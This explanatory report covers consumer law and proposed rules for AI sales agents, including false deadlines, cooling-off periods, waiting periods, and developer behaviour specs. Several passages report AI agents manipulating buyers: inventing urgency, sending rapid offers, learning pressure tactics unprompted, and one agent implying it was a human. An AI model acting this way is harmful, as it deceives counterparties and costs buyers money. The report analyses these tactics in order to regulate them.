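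It is harder to say whether point 7 of the EU blacklist covers an agent that invents a deadline without instructions, because the point refers to a false statement made "in order to" get an immediate decision. A dealer could say that it had no such purpose. A regulator could answer that the dealer told the agent to close sales and that the false deadline had no other use. Regulators can also use the general bans on misleading consumers, which, like the FTC's test for deception, depend on a statement's effect rather than anyone's purpose.

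The company that built the agent may also be liable, but this is less certain. In 2024, the US FTC issued an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It set the order aside in December 2025, which suggests it has become less willing to pursue toolmakers for what their customers might do. A developer that advertises a "create urgency" button that isn't tied to real stock levels would be easier to pursue than one that sells a general chatbot.

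Regulators are also paying attention to agents that act for buyers. In October 2026, four British regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In November, their forum, the DRCF, told ministers what the regulators expect of firms that launch these agents (DRCF, 2026).

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

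Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four further things are true:

- The aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour.
- The technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
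- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation and cause similar harm. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "or effect" mean the Act can cover agents that learn pressure tactics by trial and error, as the AI sellers in the *EvoEmo* experiment did. The European Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to. Unlike consumer law, the Act also applies to the company that puts the system on the market.

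Significant harm would be the hardest thing to prove in the car buyer's case. The harm can be financial, but the Act sets no minimum amount. Paying an extra $1,450 over six years would be painful for someone on a low income and a nuisance for someone else. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, so the same tactic would be easier to challenge if it were used on 10,000 buyers. The Act's preamble also protects ordinary lawful advertising. A regulator could challenge a single false timer much more easily under consumer law.

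### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every EU country. The proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the existing blacklist and the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, so false deadlines would remain illegal. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the regulation, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

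Article 10 would ban any online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would apply to every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases it handles itself. Because Article 10 doesn't require a false statement, a regulator could try to use it against a five-minute deadline even if the deadline is real. The term "online interface" fits a chat window better than a phone call from an AI voice.

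There would also be a new blacklist of manipulative designs, which the Commission could extend without new legislation. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Euronews counted ten entries. They include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. An agent that keeps offering a service plan after several refusals looks a lot like a nagging pop-up, but whether the blacklist would cover it depends largely on the exact wording.

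Other rules concern software that makes contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that first-time users of such an agent would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only certain kinds (such as those of $500 or more), or none. If the agent's provider earned a commission on a purchase or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to tell the user and get their confirmation regardless of that choice.

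Requiring the buyer's confirmation would stop an agent on commission from rushing through a purchase without her, but only helps if she has time to read the request. These rules exclude financial services, so they would not cover the car loan. It is also unclear how a test based on what misleads an "average consumer" would work when her agent reads the false deadline. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect people when AI agents are involved.

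### Short deadlines, long messages and business deals

A seller who sets a five-minute deadline and enforces it hasn't lied. In Europe, a regulator would have to argue that the deadline is aggressive, perhaps citing *Orange Polska*. In the United States, the FTC could argue that it is unfair, which requires showing that it causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. If thousands of buyers each lost $1,450, the injury would probably be substantial. But the seller would say that anyone could avoid it by closing the chat, and that quick sales let it charge less. If the regulator could get results from a randomised test of short and long deadlines, it could use them to answer both points.

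The law also doesn't limit how many words a seller may send per minute. But the EU directive forbids hiding important information or giving it in an unclear or untimely way, so a dealer who buries the total cost in the middle of an 1,800-word message risks breaking the law. If all thirty versions of the deal state the cost clearly, the buyer has a weaker complaint, even though she can't read them all.

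American law already gives her the figure she needs. Under the Truth in Lending Act, the lender has to show her the total of her payments in writing before she signs. For a car loan, however, the Act doesn't set a minimum time between the disclosure and the signature, so the figure can arrive along with everything else. (Rights to cancel and compulsory waits deal with this for some other purchases.)

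The FTC tried to go further with a rule for car dealers. A dealer who told a buyer that one payment option had a lower monthly payment than another would have had to say if it cost more in total. That disclosure might have saved the car buyer $1,450. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in January 2025 because the FTC had skipped a procedural step. California has since passed a similar law.

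Businesses get much less protection than consumers. The EU directive, the British rules on unfair practices and the proposed Digital Fairness Act protect only consumers. The FTC sometimes treats small firms as consumers, and a separate EU directive protects businesses from misleading advertising. The AI Act's ban isn't limited to consumers, but it requires significant harm. If a large retailer's agent hurries a small supplier into longer payment terms, the supplier would therefore depend mostly on contract law, and courts tend to expect companies to look after themselves.

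Under a 2019 EU directive, a large buyer may not cancel an order for perishable food from a smaller supplier with less than 30 days' notice. But the supplier gets no similar minimum time to consider the buyer's next offer.

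## Do cooling-off periods protect buyers?

Many laws give buyers a cooling-off period after they sign a contract, so someone who signed in a hurry can cancel without giving a reason or proving that anyone lied. Buyers rarely use this right, and researchers disagree about whether that means it is failing. All the studies in this section concern human sellers, online surveys or games between people, so applying their findings to AI agents is an inference.

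### Which sales a buyer can cancel

The rules differ most in how a sale must be made for them to apply. The last column of this table assumes the buyer started the chat herself, as the car buyer did.

| Rule | Time to cancel | Purchase made in a chat with an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Cooling-Off Rule | 3 business days | Almost certainly not covered |
| California's used-car law | 3 days | Covered if the car costs $50,000 or less |
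| EU rules on distance selling | 14 days | Usually covered if the whole deal happens remotely |
| Australia's rule on unsolicited sales | 10 business days | Not covered |

The American rule, the Federal Trade Commission's *16 CFR Part 429*, dates from when door-to-door selling was common. It applies when a seller "personally solicits" a sale at the buyer's home or at a temporary site such as a hotel room or fairground, and it excludes sales made entirely by mail or telephone. The text doesn't mention the internet, but a U.S. Army handout on the rule lists sales made entirely online among the exclusions. An AI agent in a chat window also probably wouldn't count as soliciting in person.

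The rule does little for car buyers, even when they deal with human sellers. It doesn't cover sales at a dealer's showroom, and it exempts established dealers who sell from a tent or at an auction. The FTC also rejected a proposal to extend it to used cars sold at dealers' premises, according to Auto Remarketing's *NADA*.

California has filled part of this gap. Since 1 October 2026, used-car buyers there have had three days to return their cars, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Car Buyer Protections Take Effect Thursday* (2026). Previously, dealers only had to offer a two-day return option on cars under $40,000, and they could charge for it in advance, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *California Combating Auto Retail Scams (CARS) Act* (2025) explains. The new right is included with the purchase, wherever the buyer agreed to the deal.

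Returning the car still costs money. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2025), the dealer's maximum fee is 1.5% of the price, but at least $200 and at most $600, plus $1 for each mile beyond 250. For the $29,400 car in the first example, that is $441. The fee is worth paying to get out of a loan that costs about $1,450 more, if the buyer can get the same car on the shorter loan elsewhere, but not if her only mistake was a $300 service plan. She also has to return the car in person during business hours, having driven it no more than 400 miles, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack.

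In the European Union, the 14-day cooling-off period applies to contracts made at a distance, and for goods it starts at delivery. The buyer should be covered if she agrees to everything in the chat and the dealer delivers the car, but probably not if she settles the price in the chat and signs at the showroom. The cooling-off period doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for set dates, although sites such as CheapOair have used false scarcity to sell travel.

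Since 19 June 2026, EU law has also required businesses that sell through an online interface to let buyers withdraw online. Buyers click a button marked "withdraw from contract here" and then another to confirm, according to Mondaq. The first button must be prominent and available throughout the withdrawal period, according to Better Regulation's *Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023). Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reports that Belgium had not yet written the requirement into national law as the date approached.

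A chat on a dealer's website should count as an online interface. A buyer who agrees to a deal with an AI voice over the phone would normally also have 14 days to withdraw, but might not get a withdrawal button.

Australia's cooling-off rule protects people whom a seller approaches uninvited, usually on the doorstep or by telephone. It would probably cover a sale by an AI agent that phoned the buyer unprompted, but not a sale in a chat that the buyer had started.

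### How few buyers cancel

*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) has the most detailed evidence on sellers, from a survey of American businesses that have to let customers cancel. In 2010, Sovern's three research assistants called 1,875 firms, and 200 (10.7%) agreed to answer questions. Of these, 175 were home-improvement contractors and 25 were gyms. The 155 firms that said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel estimated how many customers cancelled.

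About 35% of the firms said that customers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% put the figure at 10% or more.

Some firms may have answered "never" partly because they were small. If one customer in a hundred cancels, a contractor who has signed twenty contracts has an 82% chance of having seen no cancellations. Sovern also suspects that the firms willing to answer were more conscientious than those that weren't. Fourteen of them volunteered that competitors used high-pressure methods or that customers had complained about such methods.

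For a 2009 study, Consumer Affairs Victoria in Australia commissioned telephone interviews with 1,500 consumers and estimated that about 8% of consumers had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. This figure isn't directly comparable with Sovern's lower one because it counts people rather than contracts. Someone who signed five contracts with cooling-off rights in two years, with a 1.7% chance of cancelling each, would have about an 8% chance of cancelling at least one.

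The Victorian study also suggests a reason for Sovern's low cancellation figures. People rarely cancelled building contracts or agreements to move into a retirement village, because the talks were long and people with doubts dropped out before signing. Most of the firms Sovern surveyed did building work. A survey of sellers who close a deal in one conversation might find more cancellations, and a chat with an AI agent is closer to that kind of sale.

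The timing of the three days may matter as well. In a 1981 survey for the FTC that Sovern reviews, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers about purchases from door-to-door and similar sellers, and found nobody who had used the Cooling-Off Rule. 82% of the buyers didn't receive their goods until the three days were over, so they couldn't try them while they could still cancel. The EU starts the period at delivery, which solves this problem for goods. That does less for the car buyer, because the expensive part of her deal is the loan, and she could drive the car for a year without noticing what the loan costs.

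### Telling the buyer aloud

Sovern also compared 106 firms that told customers about the right to cancel, as well as giving them the written notice, with 51 that never mentioned it.

| What firms said about cancellations | Written notice only | Written and spoken notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No customer ever cancelled | 53% | 27% |
| None, or fewer than 1% of customers | 80% | 57% |

The difference was statistically significant and seems to arise because many people don't read contracts. One seller admitted keeping quiet because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

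The second row is weaker than it looks. Eleven firms, all of which spoke about the right, gave vague answers such as "very few", which Sovern counted as between 1% and 5%. If those answers meant less than 1%, the second-row figure for firms that spoke would rise from 57% to about 67%, and the gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to about 13. The first row doesn't have this problem, but the firms chose for themselves whether to mention the right. One contractor brought it up when a customer was "hemming and hawing", so in some cases customers' doubts may have prompted the mention.

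The FTC's rule already requires sellers to tell buyers orally, when they sign, that they have the right to cancel. About a third of the firms in Sovern's study never did, though some may have been subject to other laws that require only written notice. An AI agent could give the notice every time, and the transcript would show whether it had. It is unknown whether a sentence in a chat works as well as a person saying it face to face.

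### When the right makes it easier to say yes

People also keep things they might never have chosen, because they tend to value something more once it is theirs. Sovern describes an experiment on this "endowment effect" in which researchers gave some people a mug and others a bar of chocolate. About nine in ten of each group refused to swap. Another study found the effect even with a restaurant coupon, so a buyer may grow attached to a car that is still on the dealer's lot. She may also dislike admitting that she chose badly.

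*The Unintended Consequence of Doorstep Consumer Protection* (Hoeppner, 2012) argues that a cooling-off period can work to the seller's advantage, because a buyer who hears that she can change her mind has less reason to refuse, and once she has agreed she tends to stick with it. *Cooling off doesn't work*, by the Australian legal centre Consumer Action, says that sales staff use the right to cancel as false reassurance because they know hardly anyone will use it. The centre bases this on its casework, which doesn't show how common the tactic is.

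A made-up offer shows how the right could leave a buyer worse off. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being $400 better for her than her outside option, and a 30% chance of being $1,450 worse. She can find out which only after she signs. Without a right to cancel, signing is worth

0.7 × 400 − 0.3 × 1,450 = −$155

so she refuses. Now suppose that she can cancel free of charge, and she is 80% sure that she would do so if the deal turned out badly. Signing then seems worth

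0.7 × 400 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,450 = $193

so she accepts. If people like her actually cancel only 5% of their bad deals, signing is really worth about −$133. She would have been better off with no right to cancel, because she would have refused.

In this example, the right to cancel helps the buyer only if she would cancel a bad deal more than about 36% of the time. It harms her only if it persuades her to sign. If the five-minute deadline would have rushed her into signing anyway, she loses nothing by being able to cancel. *Model-based evaluation of cooling-off policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2021) likewise finds that such rules can help or harm buyers, depending partly on the kind of mistake buyers make when they sign.

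An AI agent could reassure a buyer at the exact moment they hesitate by saying, "You have 14 days to change your mind." This is true and useful to know, but it is also a good way to close a sale.

### Satisfied buyers or deterred sellers?

Low use doesn't prove that a cooling-off period is useless. Buyers may simply like what they bought. In the 1981 survey, 78% said they liked their purchase very much. The right to cancel may also deter bad selling, which would leave fewer buyers with a reason to cancel. Senator Frank Moss told the FTC in 1971 that a seller gains nothing by rushing a customer who can think it over and cancel.

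The number of cancellations can't settle this, because it combines two things:

share of sales cancelled = share that buyers regret × share of regretted sales that they cancel

A cancellation rate of 1% doesn't show how well the right to cancel works. Buyers might regret one sale in a hundred and cancel it, in which case the right works well, or they might regret twenty and cancel only one, in which case it works badly.

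The little evidence on regretted sales points towards the second. Michigan already had a similar law when the FTC was considering its rule. The state's consumer council had received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales, and only seven of those buyers had tried to cancel within three business days. That count leaves out buyers who cancelled without trouble, because they had no reason to complain.

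The evidence for deterrence is also mostly hearsay. Officials in several states told the FTC that complaints dropped sharply after their cooling-off laws took effect, but other witnesses saw no benefit. In another 1981 survey that Sovern reviews, 43 executives said their company had let customers cancel before the federal rule existed, and 86% of them said customers had more than three days to do so. The rule can't have changed much for those companies, but it was aimed at people who worked for other ones.

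Most of the firms in Sovern's study said the right to cancel cost them nothing or very little. Supporters can argue that it is therefore worth keeping even if it helps buyers only a little. But a right that costs sellers almost nothing also gives them little reason to change how they sell, unless the cost is low because they have already changed. Sovern worries that lawmakers may think they have solved a problem when they haven't, and so not try anything else.

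Better data would largely settle whether cooling-off periods protect buyers. Researchers could ask a random sample of buyers, a few weeks after the period ends, whether they regret the purchase, whether they knew they could cancel and whether they tried. They could also send half the buyers a neutral reminder on the second day that includes the total cost of the deal. If many more of the reminded buyers cancelled and were later glad they had, that would show that buyers who don't cancel aren't necessarily satisfied.

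To test whether the right to cancel deters bad sales practices, researchers need to compare sales with and without it. California's price limit allows one such comparison, because a used car sold for $49,900 comes with the right and one sold for $50,100 doesn't. If buyers of the cheaper cars report less pressure and fewer surprises in their loans, the threat of cancellation may be deterring dealers. Dealers could spoil the comparison by pricing cars just above the limit, though that would suggest they took the right seriously.

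Some people feel too awkward to cancel. In the first of the 1981 surveys, about a quarter of the small group who were dissatisfied but did nothing said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. Buyers may feel less awkward about cancelling if an AI agent made the sale, and the EU's withdrawal button lets them cancel without talking to anyone. A buyer's own agent could also spend the 14 days looking for a better deal and remind her to cancel if it finds one.

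### Making the buyer say yes twice

With double opt-in, a sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it later, whereas a cooling-off period lets the sale stand unless she cancels.

In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison describes an online survey in which he and Josh Newton, both of Deakin University in Australia, tested cooling-off and opt-in alternatives with 759 consumers. People offered a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when the alternative was better by their own judgment. About 30% of consumers responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

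Harrison proposes that a contract signed at home take effect only if the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it. The seller would not be allowed to contact her in the meantime. Harrison argues that a seller with a good product would still make the sale, while one who relies on pressure would lose it once the pressure wore off.

The test supports the idea that people stick with what they have signed, but it is weak evidence for a new law. It used an online survey rather than a real sale, and Harrison's article doesn't give the cancellation or confirmation rates needed to see how much better opt-in did. The legal centre that commissioned the research was already campaigning for opt-in.

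Inertia can also stop people from getting things they want. Suppose 100 people sign, and on reflection 70 want the deal and 30 don't. If 3 of the 30 cancel during a cooling-off period, the other 27 are left with a purchase they regret. Under double opt-in, all 30 avoid the purchase by doing nothing, but if 21 of the 70 forget to confirm, they lose a deal they wanted.

Whether double opt-in is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Someone who forgets to confirm can often order again the next day, but someone with an unwanted car loan could be repaying it for six years. Double opt-in therefore looks promising for car loans. For a second-hand lamp, it would mostly be a nuisance, and the lamp might go to someone else before the buyer confirms.

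A reminder would help some forgetful buyers, but if the dealer's agent may contact the buyer on the second day, it can use the reminder to start selling again. A single message with fixed wording, the total cost and two equally prominent buttons would be safer. The buyer also has to confirm the purchase herself, because automatic confirmation by her own agent would add nothing to her first yes.

### Waiting before signing

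A waiting period puts the delay before the contract takes effect. In 1968, the US Congress nearly chose this for loans secured on people's homes. Sovern recounts that the House of Representatives approved a proposal requiring lenders to disclose their terms three days before the deal. Negotiators from the two chambers then replaced it, without giving a reason, with a right to cancel within three days after the deal. Borrowers buying a home got neither protection, though lenders must now give them the final figures in advance.

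American law uses waiting periods for several other large decisions.

| Decision | Time before signing or the offer's close | What happens if the terms change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker aged 40 or over gives up age-discrimination claims | 21 days to consider, or 45 in a group redundancy | A material change normally restarts the clock |
| Person buys a franchise | 14 days with the disclosure document | 7 days with the revised contract if the franchisor changed it materially on its own initiative |
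| Person takes out a mortgage to buy a home | 3 business days with the final figures | Another 3 business days after certain major changes |
| Shareholder receives a tender offer, a public bid to buy shares | Generally at least 20 business days | Generally 10 more business days if the price changes |

If car dealers had to leave 24 hours between the final terms and the signature, and restart that wait after any material change, an AI agent that materially revised its offer every ten seconds would keep postponing its own sale. A cooling-off period doesn't prevent these rapid offers, because it starts after the buyer has given in.

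The rules on age-discrimination claims, in the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990, are the most thorough. The worker has 21 days to consider the offer. She can sign sooner, but the employer may not push her to do so by threatening to withdraw the offer or make it worse. After signing, she has a seven-day cooling-off period in which she can revoke the agreement, and the two sides can't shorten it. One weakness is that they can agree that changes to the offer won't restart the 21 days, and a firm could put such a clause in every contract its agent sends.

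Waiting before signing has clear advantages in theory. The buyer doesn't yet feel that the car is hers, and she has no decision to defend. She can also ask other dealers for prices, whereas under California's law she would learn about a better deal only after signing, when cancelling costs at least $200. Nobody seems to have tested these advantages by comparing delays before and after signing on the same real purchases.

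The drawback is that everyone has to wait, including a buyer whose car has broken down and who needs another by Monday. Lawmakers often let people waive their protection for this reason, but an AI agent could exploit a waiver that required only a ticked box. Some rules make it harder to rush people into a waiver. Under the FTC's rule, a buyer who wants urgent help, such as a repair after a burst pipe, can give up her right to cancel only by describing the emergency in a signed statement in her own handwriting. In Victoria, a customer having a damaged car repaired could waive the cooling-off period only after a day had passed.

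### Cooling off during a negotiation

More time doesn't always make people tougher. *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2015) tested whether a 24-hour cooling-off period led people to reject fewer unfair offers. The large internet experiment used the ultimatum game, the take-it-or-leave-it split described earlier.

The effect of cooling off depended on the stakes. People playing for lottery tickets with several large prizes rejected fewer unfair offers than people playing for ordinary cash, and a day's delay reduced their rejections further. The delay had no such effect on people playing for cash. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Grimm and Mengel (2011), people accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered immediately, but 60% to 80% after a delay of about ten minutes.

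The people in these games had nothing to look up and no other offers to find, so the delay could only help them get over being treated unfairly. A car buyer can use a day to read the loan agreement and call other dealers, which may lead her to refuse a bad deal. But if she already understands the offer and is only annoyed by it, an AI agent might do better by giving her a day than by giving her five minutes.

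## What rules should deployed agents follow?

A firm that deploys an AI agent can limit how the agent uses time, as can the company that built the underlying model, even if no law imposes a waiting period. No published study seems to have tested such limits on people bargaining with an AI sales agent. The case for most of them rests on theory or on studies of human sellers or of AI agents trading with each other.

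### What developers already require

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. By default, Claude should never psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, even if a business instructs it to. Examples of such manipulation include "creating false urgency, exploiting emotions, issuing threats". Claude should also refuse to help a business break consumer protection laws at a user's expense.

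The ban on false urgency covers only users, and who counts as the user depends on who set up the agent. If the dealer runs Claude on its website, the dealer is what Anthropic calls an operator and the car buyer is the user, so the ban protects her even though she is the counterparty in the deal. If she sends Claude to haggle by email instead, she is the user and the salesman reading its messages is not. Claude should still be "honest and considerate toward the other party", though it doesn't represent his interests. It should also "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", so it shouldn't invent a deadline to pressure him.

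A five-minute deadline that the dealer really enforces is a harder case. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow unusual instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, and a dealer could have one for short deadlines. But they don't allow operators, such as the dealer, to turn Claude against users' basic interests or have it withhold information in ways that damage those interests. Telling Claude to hide the total cost of a loan would probably break that rule, while telling it to send thirty accurate offers might not.

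OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the five values, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another, care, includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", which seems broad enough to include a counterparty. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already aimed to prevent serious harm "to users or others", though an extra $1,450 on a car loan might not count as serious.

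Values this broad leave a lot to the model's judgement. A five-minute deadline makes it harder for a buyer to understand and choose, but the dealer asked for it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. He considers the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

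Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Neither document binds a firm that builds its sales agent on another developer's model.

### What lawyers owe the other side

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the story, the company wants agents to handle anything from haggling over a purchase to negotiating a salary. One idea was for the user to sign a document, like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and rules. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should consult the user, and how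 suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the work. One of them described it as research into "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic declined to comment. The reported questions don't include deadlines, but a signed mandate could cover them. For example, the car buyer might forbid her agent to accept any offer she has had less than an hour to read.

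Lawyers are comparable because they also bargain on someone else's behalf. Most American states base their professional rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, under which a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. A lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer may not pretend to be neutral and must try to correct any misunderstanding about her role. If that person's interests conflict with her client's, the only legal advice she may give is to find a lawyer. She also may not use tactics that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone.

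These duties leave room for bluffing. A lawyer can ordinarily say that her client won't take less than $30,000 when he would take $29,000, because the rules treat such statements as a normal part of negotiating. But she can't invent another buyer who has offered $30,500. "This offer ends at noon" falls in between, since it describes what the client intends to do. Claude's standard is stricter, at least as written. Claude may keep the dealer's lowest price secret but may not misstate it.

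None of these duties requires a lawyer to give the other side any particular amount of time to think. A lawyer who sent thirty offers in five minutes could also argue that burdening the buyer wasn't her only purpose, because she hoped each offer would close the deal. Rules for sales agents would have to be more specific.

### Stating only real deadlines

Under one candidate rule, an agent may mention only real deadlines and must say what sets them. "This price ends on Friday because the manufacturer's rebate does" is acceptable. So is "We chose Friday ourselves", which tells the buyer that the dealer could have chosen a different day.

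The evidence that a rule against false urgency would change what buyers do comes from human sellers. In Pan and Zhao's laboratory market, sellers' false claims that an offer would expire affected whether buyers looked elsewhere. Tannenbaum's trial of AI sales agents suggests that the rule is workable for a firm, because an agent told not to create false urgency still raised revenue per visitor by 10%.

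An honest seller loses little by giving the real reason for a deadline, though it may have to reveal something it would rather keep private, such as a monthly sales target. Ordinary software could copy the deadline and the reason from the seller's price records into each offer, then block any other deadline the model writes. The agent then couldn't give buyers a made-up deadline, even if it had learned that deadlines increase sales.

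The easiest way round the rule is to make a bad deadline true, by programming the agent to withdraw every price after five minutes.

### Leaving time to read and compare

To stop that, a rule has to cover how long an offer stays open. The minimum could combine the time it takes to read the offer with the time it takes to get a few others:

minimum time = W/r + k × c

Here W/r is the time the buyer needs to read the offer (its length divided by her reading speed), k is the number of other sellers she contacts, and c is the time each one takes to give her a price. The dealer's 1,800-word offer takes her seven and a half minutes to read. If three other dealers each take twenty minutes to give her a price, the offer should stay open for at least 67.5 minutes, or until the next day if the other dealers have closed.

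The evidence is stronger for the time to compare than for the rest of this formula. In the card game, extra seconds without new prices made people accept more offers. The battery buyer gained because she could visit another shop and come back, so an extra hour in the middle of the night would help her much less.

The cost falls mainly on a seller with only one of something. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that someone else tries to buy the car while the dealer is holding it, and that the first buyer then turns it down half the time. If the dealer would have made $1,500 on the lost sale, holding the car costs it

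0.1 × 0.5 × 1,500 = $75

on average. A dealer who doesn't want to bear that cost could hold the price but not the car, and tell the buyer that someone else may get there first.

A seller could also obey the rule by raising the price that stays open. It might ask for $31,000 until tomorrow, or $30,000 if the buyer accepts within five minutes. Armstrong and Zhou's theory suggests this can be even more profitable than a plain deadline. The minimum therefore has to apply to every price the agent mentions, including discounts.

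### Making one offer at a time

A rule could also require an agent to wait for the buyer's answer before making another offer, unless the buyer asks for one. The agent would list what had changed in each new offer and keep the earlier offer open until its original deadline.

The evidence for this is weaker, since long lists of options do people little harm on average. The better argument, which comes from theory, is that a buyer has no reason to start checking an offer if a new one will soon replace it.

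The rule would sometimes get in the way of a better deal. A buyer who sees one package with early delivery and another with a longer warranty may realise which matters more to her, and the dealer may learn this too. She should be able to ask to see both packages at once.

An agent could get round the rule by asking "Would $29,400 interest you?" and claiming this isn't an offer. Any message with a new price or term should therefore count as an offer. A seller could also highlight the change that looks good, such as a lower monthly payment, and leave the buyer to find that the loan is longer. Putting the total cost first in every list of changes would make that harder.

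### Allowing pauses and outside advice

A rule could require an agent to stop sending messages and pause any deadline when a buyer asks for time to think or to consult someone. Slow negotiations between people and an AI agent can still end in deals, as they did with Walmart's chatbot, which let suppliers reply when they liked. However, Walmart didn't compare it with a faster version.

If agents let buyers pause, sellers would lose some sales. On eBay, slow replies made the other side less likely to continue, and a buyer who pauses may forget about a car she would have enjoyed. Many buyers may never ask for a pause. Sovern found that customers cancelled more often at firms that told them aloud about their right to cancel, so the agent should probably tell buyers once, without being asked, that they can pause.

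When a dealer's agent agrees to a pause, a workable rule would keep it silent until the buyer writes back or until a time she has chosen. Writing "Still thinking?" every ten minutes would break the pause. The rule would also bar the agent from recommending an adviser who earns something from the sale. Otherwise, it could send the buyer to the dealer's own finance adviser and call that outside advice.

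### Saying whose agent it is

Zack Giacomelli thought he was texting with an employee when he negotiated with BMW Toronto's "Quinn". Agents can seem human without anyone planning it. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the agent had slipped into playing a person chatting online. That excuse was harmless, but an agent could rush a buyer with a false deadline, such as having to leave for its daughter's recital.

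Disclosing only that the seller is an AI might not help much. Shen and Jin found that people adjusted an algorithm's price less because they thought it was precise and well informed. A buyer who reads "I'm an AI agent" may take the price for a neutral calculation. Adding "working for the dealer" reminds her that the price isn't neutral.

People may bargain harder with a seller's agent if they know it is an AI. In the group bargaining experiment described earlier, players earned about 18% less when the others saw them labelled as AI. Disclosure could also hurt buyers who use agents, if a dealer gives the agents worse prices than it gives people.

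Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, put this problem to Zach Shefska, who runs CarEdge, the company whose agents haggle with car dealers. He expects agents to identify themselves and accepts that dealers may need to check that a real customer has authorised them. But he thinks a dealer who gives people written prices should need a strong reason to refuse one to a customer's agent. Shefska sells such agents and would benefit from this rule, but written prices would also help buyers generally, because offers made only by phone are hard to compare.

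An agent that works for the seller should say so in its first message, and again if the buyer asks which deal to choose. Otherwise, a seller could comply with a disclosure rule by putting this information in small print. The agent could also call itself "your personal car-buying assistant", which suggests that it works for the buyer.

### Asking twice before a large purchase

A rule could require the agent to ask the buyer to confirm a large purchase at least a day after she agrees to it. The evidence for this kind of double opt-in is thin, because the only direct test described earlier used an online survey with human sellers. Asking for confirmation would also address the worry that buyers' agents will close deals without checking with anyone, as agents did in Project Deal. Anthropic notes that it doesn't think companies should deploy agents that way.

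This is probably the most expensive of the six rules, because some people will forget to confirm a purchase they wanted.

Sellers could avoid a spending threshold by dividing a purchase into smaller ones. With a $1,000 threshold, a dealer might count only the $593 monthly payment, although the buyer is agreeing to pay about $35,560 over five years. The threshold should apply to the total the buyer will owe, including extras bought in the same chat.

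### The car buyer's chat, rewritten

These are the dealer's messages from the first example, next to ones that follow all six rules. The warranty terms are made up.

| What the agent sent | What it could send instead |
| --- | --- |
| An offer of $30,000 on a five-year loan at 6.9%, which expires in five minutes | "I'm an AI agent working for the dealer. This car is $30,000. On a five-year loan at 6.9%, you'd pay about $593 a month, or $35,560 in total. The price is good until 6 p.m. tomorrow, a limit we chose ourselves. If you'd like time to think or ask someone else, I'll wait." |
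| An answer about the warranty, with a new offer of $29,400 on a six-year loan at 7.9% | "The warranty covers the engine and gearbox for a year. The offer above hasn't changed." |
| Another version, with a service plan added | Nothing, unless she asks for a lower monthly payment. Then: "A six-year loan at 7.9% would cut your payment to about $514 a month. The car would cost $600 less, but you'd pay about $1,450 more in total. The first offer is still open." |
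| A link to the loan agreement | After she chooses a loan: "Here is the loan agreement. I'll ask you to confirm tomorrow before anything is final." |

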